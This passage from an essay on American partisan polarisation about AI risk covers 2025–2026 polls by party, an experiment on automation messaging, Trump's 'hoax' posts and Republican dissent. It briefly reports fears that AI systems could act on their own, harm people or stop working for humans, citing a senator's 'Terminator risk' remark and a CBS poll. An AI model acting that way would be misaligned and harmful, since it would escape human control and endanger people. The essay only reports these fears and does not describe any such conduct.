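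Other polls from the period show similar agreement. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that they wanted AI developed carefully, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that majorities in every group chose caution. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), released in July, 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

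Even AI's effect on the environment, a subject that usually worries Democrats much more than Republicans, divided the parties less than expected. When the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute (EPIC) asked about several polluting industries in 2025, the party gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*).

### An experiment on why AI had not become a party issue

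Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tried to explain this calm. In late 2024 they ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read one of three invented political statements about the economic effects of automation and AI, or read nothing:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology.
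- The pessimistic statement predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said the future was uncertain and promised to do both.

Of the 3,304 people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each statement changed that share and the share who mentioned job losses when giving their reasons.

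| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | -2.6 | -2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

People's views shifted toward the statement they had read, but they did not become more willing to act. The researchers offered everyone a choice of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. Among people who had read no statement, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about three percentage points. About 3% of the whole sample then signed on the website, and 52% of them chose the balanced petition.

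The statements also brought opinions closer together. People who began with a favourable view of the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who began with an unfavourable view responded more to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties had little reason to campaign on this issue because they look for issues that divide voters.

This is encouraging, but the experiment left out statements from real leaders, which the party-cue account depends on. The researchers presented the statements as fictitious so that nobody would attribute them to a real leader. By "polarisation" they meant the distance between optimists and pessimists about AI, not between the parties. The statements were also about work, not extinction. In September 2026 the best-known politician in America took a side on AI, but the results show how people respond to arguments about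 it when no leader they know has done so.

### Trump's "hoax" and the Republicans who disagreed

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also compared fears about AI to those about climate change, saying they were "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam", as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports.

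That day Trump attacked the company leaders, especially Amodei, along with unnamed "Traitors, and Leakers". Five days later, in a post described in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026), he listed the campaign against AI among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left". On the party-cue account, the second message is more divisive because a Republican can agree with Amodei without feeling disloyal, but this post presented fear of AI as belonging to the other party.

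Many Republican politicians disagreed with Trump. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy warned of a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, defended Trump only by narrowing his claim, saying Trump meant that people would not all be dead in ten years.

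The dozen or so dissenters are a small part of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and some of their colleagues clearly agreed with Trump. Lower (2026), in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, an article for the conservative site RedState, celebrated a "happy consensus" among Republicans after a bill for an AI "kill switch" stalled in the Senate. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some Republicans on Capitol Hill trusted the technology but distrusted the biggest AI companies and saw the warnings as a money grab. They objected to the companies, so whether Democrats agreed would not have mattered to them.

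Republican voters had not immediately adopted Trump's position either. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. On AI, 73% of Republicans prioritised safety over innovation, not far below the 80% of Democrats who did.

But 42% of the Republicans were not sure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, and he might sway some of them by repeating his position. He has influenced Republicans' views before. In a 2017 experiment, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many sided with him in both cases.

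### Has the gap widened?

Later that month, pollsters reported much larger differences between the parties. YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, and Stan reports a New York Times/Siena poll on data centres. The table compares these results with those from Pew, *Trump and AI* and an earlier YouGov poll (2026).

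| Question | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is developing too fast | May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Against building data centres for AI | September 2026 | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI's risks are very serious | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
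| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Much of the apparent growth in the gap in the last column, from 1 point to 22 in 15 months, comes from differences between the survey questions. The Wisconsin survey counted everyone who thought AI was at least somewhat risky and found almost no gap, while YouGov counted only those who called the risks very serious and found a gap of 24 points. Both results could be true of the same people at the same time if most Republicans think the risks are real but moderate.

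Only the question about speed appears twice. Between May and late September, the Republican figure fell by 14 points and the Democratic one barely moved, so the gap grew by 13. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, because if each of the four party figures has a margin of error of 5 points, the margin on the change in the gap is √4 × 5, or 10 points. But the two polls came from different pollsters. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, whereas people volunteer for YouGov's, and that could account for several of the points. The gap on speed has probably widened since the spring, but to be sure, the same pollster would have to ask the same question again.

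Trump's posts could have widened the gap, if it did widen, but Republican concern was already falling between 2023 and 2025. The party of the president may matter as much as what he says. Republicans were the more worried party in 2023, under Biden, and Democrats are under Trump. Some people may answer questions about AI based on who is in charge of it. In a May 2026 poll, Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. If this is the main cause, the gap should shrink or reverse under the next Democratic president, unlike the climate gap, which has lasted through presidents of both parties.

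The parties still largely agree on keeping AI under control. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, as did most people in each party. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about environmental harm.

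Other September polls also found fears too common to be confined to one party. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. About two-thirds of Americans feared for human survival in Politico's poll, as did 73% in Quinnipiac's. Republicans and people who lean towards them make up about 45% of adults. Even if everyone else shared the fear in Quinnipiac's poll, about 40% of this group would also have to share it for the total to reach 73% (55 + 0.4 × 45 = 73).

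Data centres look more likely than extinction to split the parties. They involve electricity, pollution and land, which Americans already argue about along party lines, and Jacobson and colleagues warn about this kind of link to existing partisan disputes. Public concern about AI's environmental effects has grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). But the 28-point gap on building data centres is not comparable with the 13-point gap on environmental concern in 2025, so the two figures don't show a trend. A campaigner who talks about both data centres and extinction in one speech may lose Republicans who would have listened to a warning about extinction alone.

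### Does either party own the issue?

Party cues are strongest when voters trust their party on the subject, and polls disagree about which party voters trust more on AI. The New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge in mid-September (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found Democrats ahead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

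Some of the disagreement comes from which answers the polls offered. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, and 13% did. Three times as many rejected both parties when that was offered as an answer. Voters had been rejecting both for months. In an NBC News poll from early March, 33% of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI policy and 24% saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even among people who identify with a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better.

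The cues are weak for now, but the same polls give Democrats a reason to strengthen them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. A Democratic strategist who sees that figure and the party's 13-point lead on the issue will want candidates to talk about AI as often as possible. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, doing so could win Democrats votes but make Republicans less likely to agree that AI is a problem.

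### Who would speed up a split, and who would slow it

According to the party-cue account, Republicans may reject a warning from a well-known senator who caucuses with the Democrats, such as Bernie Sanders, even when everything he says is accurate. If he quotes Hinton and Bengio, Republicans may come to distrust them too. Trump can speed up the partisan split by repeating the claim that AI fears are a left-wing hoax. Republicans who contradict him slow it down, because their voters then hear conflicting cues from their own party and have to choose between them.

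Joint warnings from a Republican and a Democrat should slow the partisan split further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. Voters in either party can't tell from the sponsors' names which side to take. University scientists with no political record should help for a similar reason. Jacobson and colleagues found that academics were especially useful in keeping the support of both parties in the states, and they suggest that civil rights groups and technology executives are more likely to provoke one side.

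If organised opposition divides the public, Sanders matters less and company leaders matter more. Oil companies mostly resisted climate policy together, but AI companies disagree in public. Amodei, Altman and Musk have asked for more government oversight, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown. ABC News reports that when Trump telephoned Huang during a podcast recording on 14 September, the two agreed there was too much alarm about AI. As long as several company leaders keep warning, nobody can credibly present doubt about AI's dangers as the industry's view. The public would split by party sooner if those leaders fell silent, or if chipmakers, investors and free-market groups paid for a joint campaign and one party took it up.

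The accounts therefore differ most on Amodei. His warnings help to prevent a partisan split if the danger is organised opposition, because they keep the industry divided, but if the danger is party cues, his warnings help only while Republicans see him as a businessman. Trump has already called him a fake "perfect little angel", and praise from Democrats gives Trump's supporters more reason to count him as an opponent.
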